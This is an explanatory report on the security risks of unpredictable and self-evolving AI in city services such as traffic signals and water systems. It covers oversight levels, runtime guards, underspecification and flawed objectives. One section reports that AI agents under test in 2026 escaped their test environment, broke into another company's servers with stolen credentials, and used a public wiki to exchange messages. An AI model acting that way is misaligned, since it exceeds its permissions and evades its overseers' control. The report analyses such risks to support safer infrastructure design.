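# Unpredictable and self-evolving AI as a security risk for urban infrastructure

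## What counts as an unpredictable or self-evolving system in a city?

Urban infrastructure is the physical networks and public services a city runs on, including roads and signals, water and sewers, electricity, emergency dispatch, and the offices that handle permits and insurance. Computers have controlled much of it for decades by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. More recently, cities have begun to add learning systems, software whose behaviour comes from data. Such a system might set the length of a green light, forecast tomorrow's water demand, or warn that a generator is about to fail.

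An AI system in a city service is unpredictable if the people responsible for it cannot say in advance what it will do for every input it may meet. It is self-evolving if it changes its own behaviour after deployment, by learning from new data or by altering its own memory, tools, code or model. Both properties affect assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will meet stated requirements in its intended setting. Operators can set out that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The evidence is incomplete from the start if nobody can foresee everything the system will do, and it may become out of date if the system changes itself.

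### Operational technology and its layers

How much a mistake matters depends on where the software sits. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes through equipment such as pumps, switches and traffic signals, unlike the information technology (IT) in an office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the national cyber-security agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven other government bodies. They sort the uses of AI with the Purdue Model, a widely accepted scheme that arranges devices and networks by their distance from the physical process.

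| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses listed in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that touch the process | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
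| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and databases of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems for business processes and decisions | AI agents and large language models that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data to measure operations and detect threats |

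A traffic network roughly fits the scheme, with detectors and lamps at the bottom, followed by the controller in the roadside cabinet, the control room, and the transport department's offices at the top.

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate responses to requests in ordinary language, typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the OT network. AI agents (AI systems that plan steps and carry them out through software tools or devices) also appear in the table's row for levels 4 and 5. In this arrangement, the models closest to the machinery finish their training before they are installed, and the software with the most room to change itself is furthest away. That is somewhat reassuring, but the table mixes established uses with potential ones and doesn't show what operators have actually connected.

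### Safety, security and the loss of a service

Safety is freedom from physical harm to people and property. Security is the protection of systems and services so that only the right people can read the data (confidentiality), the data and commands are correct (integrity), and the service is there when someone needs it (availability). CISA and ASD's ACSC make the same distinction, and their examples of operational technology (OT) that can hurt people include dams, wastewater treatment and automated traffic flow.

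Security failures and safety failures can occur separately. If every light at a junction switches to flashing red, drivers treat it as a stop sign, so the loss of signal service need not hurt anyone. A leak of control-room footage breaches confidentiality but injures no one. Showing green in two conflicting directions is a safety failure, whether a forged command or a model's error caused it.

A lost service counts as a security matter even when nobody attacked it, because security includes availability, which means whether the service is working, whatever the cause. The agencies also use the term this way, for problems that can occur without an intruder. They list reduced availability among the consequences of a model losing accuracy over time, and they warn that false alarms from an AI system could cause needless downtime.

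Engineers already call breakdown without an attacker a reliability problem, so it is reasonable to object to calling it a security problem too. An attacker, unlike wear and tear, looks for the weak point and can choose the worst moment, and anyone planning defences needs to account for that difference. But the residents are without water in either case, and the operator may not know for some time whether the cause was an attack. Learning systems make the cause even harder to establish. Data poisoning, which is tampering with a system's training data to change its later behaviour, could look from the control room much like an ordinary decline in accuracy. The broad definition of security at least obliges the operator to plan for both attacks and breakdowns.

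### Unpredictable does not mean self-evolving

Many AI systems that learn from data stop learning before anyone installs them, so self-evolution is too broad as a definition of AI. It does describe what some AI can do. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2022), in *Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence*, open by describing AI as "autonomous and self-evolving", able to learn from unknown and unpredictable patterns in data, and add that AI systems can continue to evolve and improve after their design. Their description applies "unpredictable" to the data, but the more pressing question for a city is whether the system's own behaviour is predictable.

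If the makers of a traffic signal controller train its neural network and freeze it before installation, the controller no longer learns. It may still be unpredictable, because its cameras and detectors can produce more combinations of readings than anyone could list or test.

Less commonly, a system can change itself and still be predictable. For example, a traffic-signal controller might recalculate the average number of arriving cars each night and shift the next day's green time by at most two seconds, following a published formula. It changes its own behaviour after deployment, but an engineer could work out beforehand what it would do for any set of counts. A conventional fixed-time signal is neither self-evolving nor unpredictable, while an agent that writes new tools for itself is probably both.

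CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different responses. Removing that randomness would make the output repeatable, but an operator still wouldn't know what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried.

### Five grades of change

How far a system changes after installation, and at whose hand, is a matter of degree. Five grades cover the range:

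1. A fixed model in a changing city. The software stays as installed while the traffic, the weather or the pipes around it change.
2. A model that its supplier retrains. People collect newer data, train a new version and install it.
3. Online learning. The system updates its model continuously from the data it receives in service.
4. An agent that adds to its memory or tools. The underlying model may stay the same, but the agent stores notes or writes small programs and draws on them later.
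5. A system that alters its own code or model. It can rewrite the program that makes the decisions, or the procedure by which it learns.

To state the differences exactly, we can write a controller as a = f(x; w), where x is the sensor readings, a is the action, and w is the weights, the numbers set during training.

In a fixed model, the parameters w stay constant and only the readings x vary. Problems can still arise if the readings begin to differ from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy or change in behaviour that can follow as the surroundings or the system itself change.

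When a supplier retrains the model, new weights w′ replace w on a chosen date. Under online learning, the weights change over time according to w(t+1) = U(w(t), d(t)), where d(t) is the latest batch of data and U is the update rule. The system's behaviour can then depend on all the data it has received since installation. Identical controllers installed at different junctions will gradually come to behave differently.

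An agent with a memory chooses its action by a = f(x, m(t); w), where m(t) is its store of notes and tools at time t. The agent's actions help determine what the store holds next. The weights w stay the same, so an inspector who checked only them would find no change. In the last grade, the rules f and U can also change, so even a full record of them at installation is not enough to establish how the system will decide or learn a year later.

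A fixed model and a model retrained by its supplier are not self-evolving in the strict sense, because the change comes from the city in the first case and from people in the second. Both can still cause harm; a retrained model, for example, may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to retest. But retraining has a date and a person responsible for it, and an operator can in principle go back to the old version. The self-evolving part of the scale starts with online learning and continues with the agent grades, which researchers have started to study in experiments.

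The border between supplier retraining and online learning is not always clear. Suppose a supplier's server gathers a week of data every Sunday, trains a new version of the model and sends it to the junctions without anyone checking it. The supplier is nominally retraining the model, but in effect the whole system, server included, is changing itself. A workable test is whether somebody outside the system accepts each change before it takes effect.

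A second confusion, between adapting and learning, matters more for reading what cities publish. "Adaptive" signals respond to live traffic as a thermostat responds to room temperature, without necessarily learning from it. Their weights, if they have any, can stay the same for years.

### The U4SSC model and its levels of human involvement

United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), an initiative involving many United Nations bodies, published a guide in 2026 that distinguishes adapting from learning. In *Autonomous cities and AI*, Geray models an autonomous city system as five parts. Sensors collect readings, and a perception component turns them into a picture of the surroundings. A decision-making component chooses an action and translates it into instructions, which actuators carry out. A learning module uses sensor data, records of past performance and outside data to refine the models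 behind perception and decision-making.

At a junction, for example, cameras would film the approaches, software would count the queues, a program would pick the next green, and the controller would switch the lamps. The learning module, if there is one, would compare the delays with earlier results and adjust how the system counts queues or picks the next green. Geray notes that a system can sense its environment and decide by a pre-defined method without changing its decisions based on experience.

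The guide then grades the human role on four levels:

- Human-in-the-loop: the system only advises. A person reviews its output, decides and starts the action.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts by itself within tightly defined limits while a person monitors it continuously and can step in.
- Human-in-command: people set the objectives and the rules, but take no part in individual actions.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts with no human intervention, monitoring or possibility of override during the operational cycle.

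As people supervise less closely along this scale, safety depends more on other protections. One is a runtime guard, a simpler, separately checked component that blocks or replaces a learning system's unsafe actions during operation. Another is a fallback, a conventional control mode or manual procedure for when the operator does not trust the learning system.

Geray asks assessors to apply the four levels separately to perception, decision-making and learning, which is useful because the levels can differ within one system. For example, control-room staff could approve every signal plan by hand while the model that proposes the plans updates itself each night without review. Decision-making would then be human-in-the-loop and learning human-out-of-the-loop, so a city that reported only the level for decisions would make the system appear better supervised than it is.

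However, the assessment's two questions about learning leave out who releases a change. They cover whether the system adjusts its operation based on past interactions and whether it improves over time through some form of learning. Assessors could answer yes for both a model that a supplier retrains twice a year and one that rewrites its weights every minute. They could distinguish the two by using the four levels carefully, but the wording of the questions doesn't require it.

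### What cities have installed

The best-known candidate for a self-evolving city system is City Brain, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched in Hangzhou in 2016, at first to relieve congestion. *City brain*, a technical paper from 2019, describes a chain from recognising what is in city video, through prediction and optimisation, to intervention. That same year Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reported that City Brain's traffic lights at expressway entrances carried out "self-assessment and self-regulation" every two minutes. This means that a controller measures the traffic and resets the lights, which a system with frozen weights can do, so the phrase is not evidence of self-evolution. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* claims that automated signal control raised average speeds by 15% on the roads concerned in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan District. That is the supplier's own figure, and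 traffic flow can improve whether or not the system learns in service.

The "self-evolving" label became explicit with City Brain's third version. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes the launch, which brought in the language model DeepSeek-R1, as integrating "self-evolving digital intelligence" into urban management. Digital China Summit (2025) repeated the claim, describing a self-evolving "digital heart". The functions the Hangzhou government lists are more ordinary: a virtual police officer that guides residents through household registration, an assistant for medical insurance, and a monitor for geological surveys that has processed 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 risk alerts. The announcement mentions no mechanism by which any of them changes itself while in use. China Daily's *Hangzhou wins BRICS sustainable cities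 and communities award* uses "continuous evolution" to refer to City Brain's sequence of versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. On this evidence, City Brain belongs with the systems that a supplier updates.

In December 2025, a traffic-control robot began work on a road in Hangzhou's Binjiang district, giving hand signals and reminding riders without helmets to put them on. China Daily's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025) cites Zhang Wanzhe of the district's traffic police as saying that the robot's model improves through continuous learning at real intersections. Taken literally, this describes online learning on a public road. The statement is equally consistent with engineers collecting the robot's footage and retraining the model at the office, which would put the robot one grade lower. The article does not explain how the model learns, and the difference between these two readings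 matters for assurance.

Adaptive traffic signals are more widespread and easier to classify. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, describe the system in Tongzhou District. In quiet hours, each junction optimises its own timing. Between quiet and peak hours, the system sets up a green wave, so that a driver who has stopped once can pass the next three or four junctions. At peak times, it coordinates the lights of a whole area and diverts traffic at the edges. They report a 15.6% rise in average speed and a 32.5% fall in average travel time on main roads, but describe no comparison area that would rule out other causes. The system changes mode, but they don't describe it revising its own model. They concede that it could respond more flexibly to special situations, which is a kind of unpredictability that a fixed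 model can have.

*AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) reports that an "AI agent" from the company ZKBRAIN now adjusts signals at 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian District. It can produce 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and, in congestion, extend a green light by one to 15 seconds. The report doesn't mention memory or self-made tools, which the word "agent" might suggest. If the 15-second limit is fixed, it also limits the effect of any single odd decision about a green light. *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (Shanghai government, 2025) describes a traffic model trained on police strategies and road-network rules. The upgraded platform monitors traffic, raises congestion alerts and diagnoses common problems across 33,000 intersections. That is a very large reach for one system, but the learning described in the account took place before the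 model was put into use.

Research on signal control goes further than these deployments, mostly by using reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a score (higher for less delay, for instance) and shifts towards those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) trained such a controller for a single junction in simulation, using real traffic-demand profiles. In the simulator, the controller cut delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time signals and by 34.4% compared with actuated signals, which lengthen or shorten the green when detectors register vehicles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reproduced the full eight-phase signal layout that field controllers use and found smaller gains, with 11 to 32% less delay across movements than a well-tuned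 actuated system.

The two papers disagree about whether this kind of control is ready for real use. The single-junction study describes its method as suitable for real-world deployment. The robustness study says several challenges remain, including the simplified signal timings in many earlier studies and too little testing under varying demand. The second view seems better founded, because the first controller has not yet dealt with neighbouring junctions. Both studies trained their controllers in a simulator. A city that installed either controller with its weights frozen would have a fixed model, even though the controller was trained by trial and error.

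There is less public information about water and power. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* lists predictive maintenance, infrastructure monitoring, demand forecasting and operational decision-making as current uses in sectors such as these. The joint guidance gives a fictional example of predictive maintenance, in which a model is meant to detect the likely failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The worst outcome it describes is staff replacing equipment too early. A fixed model, or one that a supplier retrains, would suit uses like this. Demand forecasting is the most likely of the four to end up using online learning, because new consumption figures arrive every day and refitting the model to them is easy to automate. Neither document gives an example of a pump or substation whose controller changes its own model while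 operating.

### Valencia and Budapest

U4SSC's *Autonomous cities and AI* has nine accompanying case studies. Neither the Valencia study nor the Budapest study describes a system that learns while in operation, although these two cover the widest range of services that might.

The main example in *AI-driven autonomous urban systems in Valencia, Spain* (Wise, 2026) is waste collection, which uses sensing and optimisation. Sensors in the bins (262 in the 2019 pilot) report how full they are, and software plans the lorries' routes accordingly. The reported results need caution because the paper puts the saving in operating costs from smart waste management at 30% in one passage and 12% in another. It also credits smart parking with cutting search times by 40% but elsewhere calls the parking scheme forthcoming.

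Wise's *AI-driven urban transformation and autonomous systems in Budapest, Hungary* comes closer to describing a self-evolving system. Wise writes that the city has been refining its technologies since 2023 using operational data, which most naturally means that people study the data and improve the product. Wise also says that waste-collection vehicles and energy management run with minimal human oversight, and credits smart-grid projects with a 15% cut in energy consumption. If this description is accurate, the energy system deserves a closer look more than the other cases here, because it would matter a good deal if a grid controller with minimal human oversight did learn while in use.

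The study's labels do not help settle the point. It uses a three-way scale instead of the guide's four levels, and classifies driverless vehicles with a standby operator as "human only", although they would be human-on-the-loop on Geray's scale. Its references list organisations but no documents, so a reader cannot trace the figures.

### How much of the risk is already here

Unpredictability and the two lower grades of change are already risks. Traffic and maintenance models are in service, the cities around them change, and suppliers replace old versions with new ones. Much of what can go wrong with learning systems in cities can go wrong without a self-evolving system.

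The evidence for self-evolution in the strict sense is much weaker. The only evidence of online learning in a city service is one police officer's remark about one robot. None of the deployments above is an agent that adds to its own memory or tools while controlling OT, or a system that rewrites its own code. There are signs of movement toward such systems. Digital China Summit reports that Hangzhou is developing an intelligent agent for the whole city, and the joint guidance already includes AI agents in its scope. But Geray, who wrote a guide to autonomous cities, still calls the concept "largely exploratory".

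This does not prove that cities have no self-evolving systems. RAND Europe, which is building a framework with the UK's AI Security Institute for monitoring AI in national infrastructure, finds "limited visibility" of where and how operators deploy AI, how dependent on it they have become, and whether they have adequate safeguards. The project draws its detailed evidence from energy and water, two of the sectors where a city would most need this information. Published accounts can make self-evolving systems seem more or less common than they are, because announcements call ordinary products self-evolving and technical descriptions often omit how a model receives its updates. Any estimate of their number would be worth little until operators record who or what can change each system.

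## Why can a learning system's behaviour not be fully predicted?

An engineer can predict any single decision of a signal controller with frozen weights by running a copy of the software on the same readings. But there are too many possible readings to test them all, so the engineer has to infer how the controller will behave in untested cases from the tested ones, and that inference can fail for several reasons.

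### Inputs unlike the training data

Training adjusts a model until it does well on the examples in its data, but puts little constraint on what the model does elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compares a controller trained on a single demand pattern (how many cars per hour go from each approach to each exit) with one trained on three. It tests both on patterns that neither was trained on, and scores the difference between patterns from 0 (identical) to 1.

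The controller trained on a single traffic pattern still beat a well-tuned actuated signal on most movements when the test pattern was 0.216 away from its training pattern. When the distance was 0.603, it delayed eastbound cars longer than the actuated signal did. The controller trained on three patterns performed much better on that same traffic. This is encouraging, but the test was also closer to its training, since one of its three patterns was only 0.349 away.

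When a lane is blocked, the number of cars changes, and drivers also slow down, change lanes and look for other routes. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) simulates such blockages on an artificial grid and on four networks modelled on Cologne and Ingolstadt. In one Ingolstadt corridor, travel times under a type of controller trained without incidents were 154% higher during incidents than in training. Some of that increase comes from the blocked road itself and would occur under any controller.

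Controllers trained only on ordinary traffic often handled incidents better than controllers trained on them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that incident training fitted the controllers too closely to the particular blockages used in training. Varied training probably helps when later conditions resemble those in training, as with the demand patterns, but roads can be blocked in far more ways than a training run can include.

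Which method would work best in each network was also hard to predict. With incidents in the Cologne corridor, cars took 117 seconds on average under a fixed-time plan and between 127 and 190 seconds under four learned controllers, all of which had trained with incidents. In the wider Ingolstadt network, cars took 263 seconds under the best learned controller and 309 under the fixed-time plan.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes the same point about infrastructure in general. Designers typically build AI systems for uncertainty that statistics can describe, but a crisis can create uncertainty that statistics cannot. The paper argues that a system without adequate rules for the conditions it meets may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. This argument draws on earlier literature, and the paper reports no new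 experiment. The list is still useful to a control room because a pump that does nothing needs a different response from one that keeps switching on and off.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose an engineer trains a model to set the speed of a storm pump from two readings, the rainfall r and the water level in the sewer l, both scaled from 0 to 1. In the station's records the two always rise and fall together, so r = l. Any rule of the form

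speed = w₁r + w₂l, with w₁ + w₂ = 1,

then fits the records equally well, and a test on records that the engineer held back can't tell the rules apart. One dry day a blockage fills the sewer, so that r = 0 and l = 1. The pump speed is now w₂. With weights between 0 and 1, training could have left it anywhere from a standstill to full speed.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and the models may behave differently from one another in new conditions.

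D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the standard test the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. A larger model trained on much more data did better on both tests, but the accuracy of its copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

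The team found a similar pattern in ten models that detect eye disease. The models agreed closely on images from the types of camera in their training data but diverged on images from a new type. A city could cause the same problem by replacing its junction cameras with another make. Two copies of a vehicle-counting model that scored equally in the acceptance test might then produce different counts, and the city could not tell from the test results which copy was better.

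Six years later, researchers are still working out the consequences of these results. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to show that variation between random seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. A city that compares two bidders by testing one trained model from each has the same problem.

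Random seeds can affect performance even in ordinary conditions. *OracleTSC* (2026), which trains a language model to control a signal, reports travel times from 140.2 to 243.5 across three runs at a simulated junction. The slowest figure is 74% above the fastest, a difference most drivers would notice. The paper nevertheless calls the range narrow and the performance stable, and no run collapsed. An operator could detect this kind of difference before installation by testing the copy it intends to install.

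### Opacity

In a conventional traffic signal, an engineer can read a rule such as "end the green if no car has passed for three seconds" and work out what the signal will do in an untested case. A neural network has no such rule to read. In *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*, a survey of the obstacles to AI in city services, Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020) include a lack of interpretability, which means that people can't understand what caused a model's decision.

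Even an operator with access to every number in a model may not know what the model responds to, so secrecy isn't the main problem. The eight-phase signal controller, for example, has hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units, with about 41,000 weights between them. An engineer could read every weight and still not know whether the controller responds to the length of a queue or to something that usually accompanies it. Similarly, it may be unclear whether a model that predicts pump failures reacts to vibration or just to the time of year.

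Opacity makes a model's odd behaviour hard to find by inspection, though it doesn't cause that behaviour. A weakness from narrow training or underspecification can therefore go unnoticed until it causes a failure. Methods for explaining a model's decisions may help, though Ahmad and colleagues point out that explanations can also help an attacker.

### Randomness in language models

A large language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. An assistant that answers questions about permits can therefore give different answers to the same question, some of them wrong.

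Repeated trials can measure this kind of unpredictability, but rare errors take many trials to find. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 to a common question is wrong. A tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no error (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If residents ask it 500 times a day, they will get a wrong answer once every two days on average.

Consistent answers can also mislead. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with deliberately vague descriptions, collecting ten programs for each. Vagueness made the programs less consistent on average, but all ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the task. If control-room staff ask for a program that lists junctions with "long queues", ten matching programs may only mean that the model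 interpreted "long" the same way each time, which may not be what the staff meant.

### Objectives that leave something out

A system can also surprise people by doing well at a goal that was incomplete. Suppose that a signal controller compares the waiting that has built up on a side street with the cost of switching the lights. Stopping the main road delays 20 cars by 10 seconds each, which costs 200 vehicle-seconds. If n cars are waiting on the side street and arrived together t seconds ago, the controller switches when

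n × t ≥ 20 × 10.

The controller gives five waiting cars a green light after 40 seconds, but a lone car has to wait 200 seconds. This is correct by the controller's own measure, because nobody specified that a 200-second wait for one driver is worse than a 10-second wait for each of 20 drivers.

The simplest fix is a maximum-wait rule, which forces a switch after, say, 90 seconds. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (Raeis and Leon-Garcia, 2021) instead changes the penalty the controller minimises, because minimising total waiting can leave some vehicles with intolerably long waits. Each vehicle that waits w seconds adds w + αw² to the penalty, where α sets how much weight long waits get. With α = 2, a value tested in the paper, each of the 20 cars adds 10 + 2 × 10² = 210, so a switch adds 4,200. A lone car's penalty reaches that total after about 46 seconds.

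| Cars waiting on the side street | Total waiting only | With a 90-second maximum | With squared waits, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 s | 90 s | 46 s |
| 2 | 100 s | 90 s | 32 s |
| 5 | 40 s | 40 s | 20 s |

The maximum-wait rule changes only the extreme cases, not the busy ones. It also lets the operator promise before installation, without understanding the weights, that no detected car will wait much more than 90 seconds.

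Guaranteeing a maximum wait can delay traffic on the main road. If a new lone car arrived each time the last one left, the controller would interrupt the main road about 40 times an hour instead of 18, adding 4,400 vehicle-seconds of delay. The guarantee also fails if the detector is broken, because the timer never starts. And if three other directions each need at least 35 seconds, a driver who just misses a green will wait at least 105 seconds, whatever the rule requires.

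The threshold in this example is easy to predict because it is a written formula. A controller that learns by trial and error may arrive at a quite different rule. Designers usually give future waiting slightly less weight than present waiting, for instance by multiplying it by 0.99 for each future step, as in the eight-phase study. Suppose that the score at each step is minus the number of cars waiting, that a step lasts one second and that the main road stays busy. Even if the lone car waits for ever, its weighted waiting adds up to only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Serving it makes 20 cars wait for ten steps, which adds up to about 191, so the best policy by this measure is never to give the side street a green light.

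If a step lasts five seconds, the lone car's total is still 100, but the interruption takes two steps and totals about 40. The best policy is now to serve the car at once. Changing the step length, a technical setting unrelated to fairness, switches the side street from no service to immediate service.

Experiments show milder versions of the same effect. In the eight-phase study, the controller with varied training gave slightly longer delays to two left turns with only 60 cars an hour. The researchers say this is because it minimises total delay. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) studied robot vehicles that learn when to enter junctions without signals. Under an earlier method with no fairness term, at least one approach had average waits above a minute for 270 to 437 seconds at a stretch. Adding a penalty for unequal queues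 reduced this to 139.5 seconds with 90% robot vehicles. Long waits on some approaches are not limited to learning systems, as conventional signals did worst in the simulation, with at least one approach averaging waits above a minute for the whole 500 seconds measured.

Sometimes a learning system performs poorly even on its designers' stated goal. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares several scores for training the same kind of controller. A score based directly on waiting time led to an average queue of 79.8 vehicles, longer than under either of the two conventional controllers, while a score based on the change in waiting time led to an average queue of 13.6. Someone who knew only that the designers wanted less waiting could not have predicted which queue would result.

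A traffic controller can be trained to keep within a limit on waiting and still exceed it. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (Satheesh and Powell, 2025) restricts how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row the controller may skip one. The method enforces these limits through penalties during training, with a cap on expected violations. The controller learns to break the limits less often, which is useful, but the operator still can't guarantee that it never will.

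### Yampolskiy's argument about more capable systems

All these causes apply to systems much less capable than the engineers who install them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes a more general claim about systems smarter than people. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals.

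His proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats, is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. By definition, nobody is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The weak step in Yampolskiy's argument is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone with a copy of the software could predict its decisions by running it, which takes a computer but no special insight. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that running the copy only produces the decision early, and that a person would still have to judge whether it was good.

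He also applies the idea to narrow systems. The developers of the chess program Deep Blue knew it would play to win but didn't know which move it would make next. Similarly, when a program schedules a city's water pumps more cheaply than the engineers can, they can't name its schedule in advance, because if they could, they wouldn't need the program.

The chess example also suggests a reply to Yampolskiy. The developers couldn't predict the program's move, but they could be sure it would be legal, because the program picked only from legal moves. An operator may likewise be able to prove a bound on a system's behaviour without predicting each action. In the notation a = f(x; w), this means proving that a belongs to a permitted set for every x.

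The eight-phase signal controller has a bound of this kind. It can choose only among eight pairs of compatible greens, and the software around it blocks any choice that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance period. As long as that software and the lamps work, no setting of the weights can produce two conflicting greens, even in traffic that nobody has tested.

Yampolskiy agrees that statistical prediction remains possible and cites work on processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable although their details are not. Yet he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That follows only if safety requires someone to foresee each action, which it mostly doesn't for a traffic signal. His conclusion is harder to dismiss for a system that writes free text or code, because nobody has a complete list of harmless outputs.

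It is also harder to prove properties of a network than of the simple software around it. One property that can be proved is certified local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular input will alter the model's output. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that identically built models can differ greatly on this measure depending on the random seed. For models that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The proofs are sound for the inputs they cover, but the advantage of the best-certified model may disappear on new images.

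### What undecidability implies for one controller

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. Engineers may still be able to prove what they need about a single program, such as the one in the roadside cabinet, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can verify software.

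In principle, engineers could check everything a frozen signal controller might do, because it always finishes its calculation and its readings come from a finite list. With 12 lanes and up to 30 cars in each, there are 31¹², or about 8 × 10¹⁷, possible sets of counts. Checking them all at a billion a second would take 25 years. Engineers can reduce the work by proving something about whole ranges of readings at once, or by placing a simple runtime guard after the network and verifying the guard instead.

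Rice's theorem matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because the operator has to judge programs that don't exist yet. No automatic checker can pass every safe program and stop every unsafe one. A strict checker could still stop every unsafe program by passing only those it can prove safe. It would also refuse some harmless programs, which a water utility could probably accept.

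### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also disclosed a separate incident in which its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board.

Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reports two interpretations of such events. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", and some researchers find it increasingly plausible that AI systems could start pursuing their own aims. Others blame the people in charge. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents did what they had learned to do in training, that they communicated because they were rewarded for it, and that the test environment's security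 was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the break-in negligence.

The two readings are compatible. If Misra is right, this is another case of an objective that left something out, because the training rewarded communication without adequately ruling out the wrong channels. Better containment would have stopped the break-in, and OpenAI could have provided it without foreseeing exactly what the agents would try, but it wouldn't have made their attempt easier to predict. So far, the evidence for poor containment seems stronger than the evidence that the agents had their own aims, because pursuing a goal that people had set is enough to explain what they did.

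Neither incident involved a pump or a traffic signal, and the signal controllers described above couldn't do anything similar because they only choose which lights turn green. An agent can send messages, run commands and write programs, so nobody can list all its possible actions. The incidents therefore matter mainly for cities that give an agent a login to a control system, or run one on an office network connected to the machinery. Blaming the incidents on negligence should not reassure those cities much. Gulf News notes that water treatment systems and other small operators can take years to patch their software and build defences, and they would have to contain an agent that had already got past its maker's safeguards.

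## How does a system become less safe as the city changes and the model is retrained?

A demand-forecasting model with frozen weights will still produce the same forecast from the same readings in ten years, but that forecast may be wrong by then because the city has changed. Retraining can correct such errors, but it can also introduce new ones that an ordinary accuracy test may miss.

### A heatwave and a new water tariff

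Suppose a water utility fills its tanks overnight to meet the next day's demand, which a model forecasts from the expected temperature. In the training data, each person used 200 litres a day at 20°C and 5 litres more for every degree above that. How often each temperature occurs, written P(x), can change separately from how much water people use at a given temperature, written P(y|x), where x is the input and y is the outcome.

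A heatwave changes P(x), the distribution of the model's inputs. It brings a run of 38°C days, hotter than any in the training data, but people respond to heat as they always have and use 290 litres of water each. A model that extends the straight-line relationship between temperature and water use will forecast this correctly. A model built from decision trees forecasts from averages of past days, so it can't go beyond the range of its data. If the hottest training day was 32°C, it will forecast about 260 litres and leave the tanks 10% short.

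Suppose a new tariff changes P(y|x) by cutting water use by 10% at every temperature. On a 25°C day the model still forecasts 225 litres, but people use about 203. The tariff doesn't affect the temperatures, so the utility can find this error only by comparing its forecasts with actual use. Overestimates are mostly wasteful, although water that stands longer in the tanks loses some of its disinfectant. A more dangerous error could follow if the utility retrains the model and the city then withdraws the tariff, because the new forecasts would be 10% too low.

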